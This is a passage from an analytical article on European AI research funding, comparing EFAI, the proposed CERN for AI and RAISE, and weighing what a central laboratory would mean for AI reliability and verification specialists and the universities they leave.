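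The research directions that Libnanews reports from the launch statement are models of the physical world, methods of learning, simulation, and tools that speed up scientific discovery. They do not include reliability. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* lists nearly the same subjects. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) instead describes EFAI as a way to foster new European start-ups.

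A verification specialist might still find useful work at EFAI. A model of the physical world predicts how a scene changes after an action, such as what a camera will show after a car brakes. Cai and colleagues used a similar tool, an image generator, in their proof about the braking system. Better models of the physical world could make such proofs more relevant to real roads. But EFAI might employ her mainly to build the models, leaving her little time to prove anything about the systems that use them.

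An advisory committee will help select the director and the first research programmes, so the founders could still include reliability in those programmes. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Society and Piotr Sankowski, who leads the Polish research institute IDEAS.

EFAI's commitment to open science could also cause problems for security researchers. A university can reuse a method or a model only if the laboratory publishes it, but publishing an attack before companies have fixed the weakness may help criminals. The founders have not yet decided the terms on which the laboratory will publish results and models.

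### The open letter and the next EU budget

Two weeks before EFAI's launch, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists from all 27 member states asked EU leaders for a dedicated AI budget for 2028 to 2034. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) names Yann LeCun, Sepp Hochreiter and Schölkopf among the scientists who signed. The signatories warned that whatever the EU does not secure in the current negotiations will not exist before 2035.

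The signatories want the EU and member states to jointly fund independent flagship institutes on the ELLIS model. Their four other priorities are simpler rules, access to capital, public investment and a permanent strategy with yearly targets. They did not name a sum, and reliability is not one of the five priorities. An institute for general AI research could hire reliability specialists, as Tübingen did, but it would not have to.

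Such institutes need not be very expensive. The one in Tübingen averages €12.5 million a year, so one of the same size in every member state would cost

$$27 \times 12.5 \times 7 \approx 2{,}360$$

million euros over the seven-year budget. The Commission has proposed €175 billion for the next research programme. If the EU paid half the cost of the institutes, it would need less than 1% of that. CFG's laboratory, by contrast, would cost nearly a fifth of the whole programme in its first three years, although national governments and companies would share the bill.

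Twenty-seven institutes of equal size might spread researchers too thinly. A few institutes dedicated to reliability would give specialists more colleagues, but each government required to contribute would want one in its own country. Joint funding would make jobs more secure, because an institute could keep part of its staff if either the EU or the national government withdrew.

The EU could also pay for the institutes by taking money from existing programmes. When the Commission announced its AI investment plan in February 2025, a spokesperson for the industry association DigitalEurope told Science|Business that none of the €50 billion in public funds was "fresh". If money for new institutes came out of the ERC's budget, for example, the posts they created would mean fewer grants for other specialists.

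| | CERN for AI | RAISE pilot | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €30–35 billion proposed | €107 million, plus €600 million planned for computing | over €1 billion in cash, computing and engineering help |
| Length | estimate covers the first three years | pilot under Horizon Europe, which ends in 2027 | private support promised for five years |
| Employer | the laboratory or an outside group's institution | existing institutions | the laboratory |
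| Renewal | none yet; the laboratory does not exist | no permanent budget yet | no published rule |
| When the money ends | members would have to fund it again | institutions or another funder have to pay | governments, companies or new donors have to pay |
| Who stayed | not applicable | too early to tell | has not begun hiring |

### How CERN employs its people

CERN itself is a poor model for bringing all the researchers in a field to one place. It has about 2,700 staff, only a few per cent of whom are research physicists. Most of the others are engineers, technicians and administrators who build and run the machines. More than 11,000 visiting scientists use the machines, and universities and institutes in their own countries pay their salaries.

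This works well for particle physics because no university could afford its own large accelerator. A physicist from Vienna can help build a detector, spend some months in Geneva and analyse the data at home. She keeps her students and her career in Austria, and the country has a reason to continue funding physics in Vienna.

A CERN for AI on this pattern would have a few hundred engineers who maintained large models, computers and testing software for researchers elsewhere. Most of these researchers could work remotely, though they might need to come in person for work on models or attacks that are too sensitive to share. CFG's single talent hub would instead have its own research teams.

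CERN's arrangement, however, relies on home institutions to offer permanent jobs. A postdoc whose contract in Vienna ends after two years still needs a salary, even if she can use a computer in another country. Shared machines would help temporary staff only if universities also created permanent posts. Many of CERN's own staff also start on contracts of several years and have to compete for permanent jobs.

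### What happens to the places left behind

The economist Fabian Waldinger studied German universities after the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwanted scientists in 1933. He found no evidence that the scientists who remained published less because their departments had lost good colleagues. But doctoral students in mathematics whose departments had lost leading professors were less likely to publish their theses in a top journal or to become professors themselves.

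These expulsions were very different from a professor accepting a better job. Pierre Azoulay, a co-author of the Howard Hughes study, and two colleagues examined ordinary moves by leading life scientists in America. After a scientist left, researchers at the old location kept citing her earlier articles almost as often as before. Local inventors cited her work less in their patents, which suggests that companies rely more than academics do on having a scientist nearby.

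If the same is true of AI reliability, a verification professor who left Munich for a central laboratory would probably do little harm to her colleagues' research. Her students and the Bosch engineers who consulted her would have more to lose. A laboratory could reduce the damage by letting her keep supervising students in Munich, as CISPA researchers do in Hamburg.

Suppose a new laboratory recruited 20 professors, each of whom had been training one new specialist a year. If their universities took two years to fill the chairs, Europe would train 40 fewer specialists. If the universities left the chairs empty, it would train 200 fewer over ten years, perhaps more people than the laboratory could hire. Universities would probably fill most of the chairs, but they might appoint experts in another subject.

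Bringing researchers together at one site has benefits for some of this work. One site is easier to protect than twenty, which matters if researchers handle model weights that a hostile government might try to steal. Verification, safety and security specialists who share a building could also meet more often than members of a consortium that gathers once a year. The case for a single site is strongest for testing very large models and studying their internal workings, because this requires expensive computing and people who can keep the models secure.

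It is much weaker for proofs about braking controllers or medical devices, which need little computing but regular contact with manufacturers. Many specialists would also refuse to move. A researcher whose partner works and whose children go to school in Vienna might prefer an ordinary software job there to a post at a laboratory abroad. A central employer could offer her a permanent contract and let her stay at her university, with regular visits to the laboratory for work that has to be done on site.
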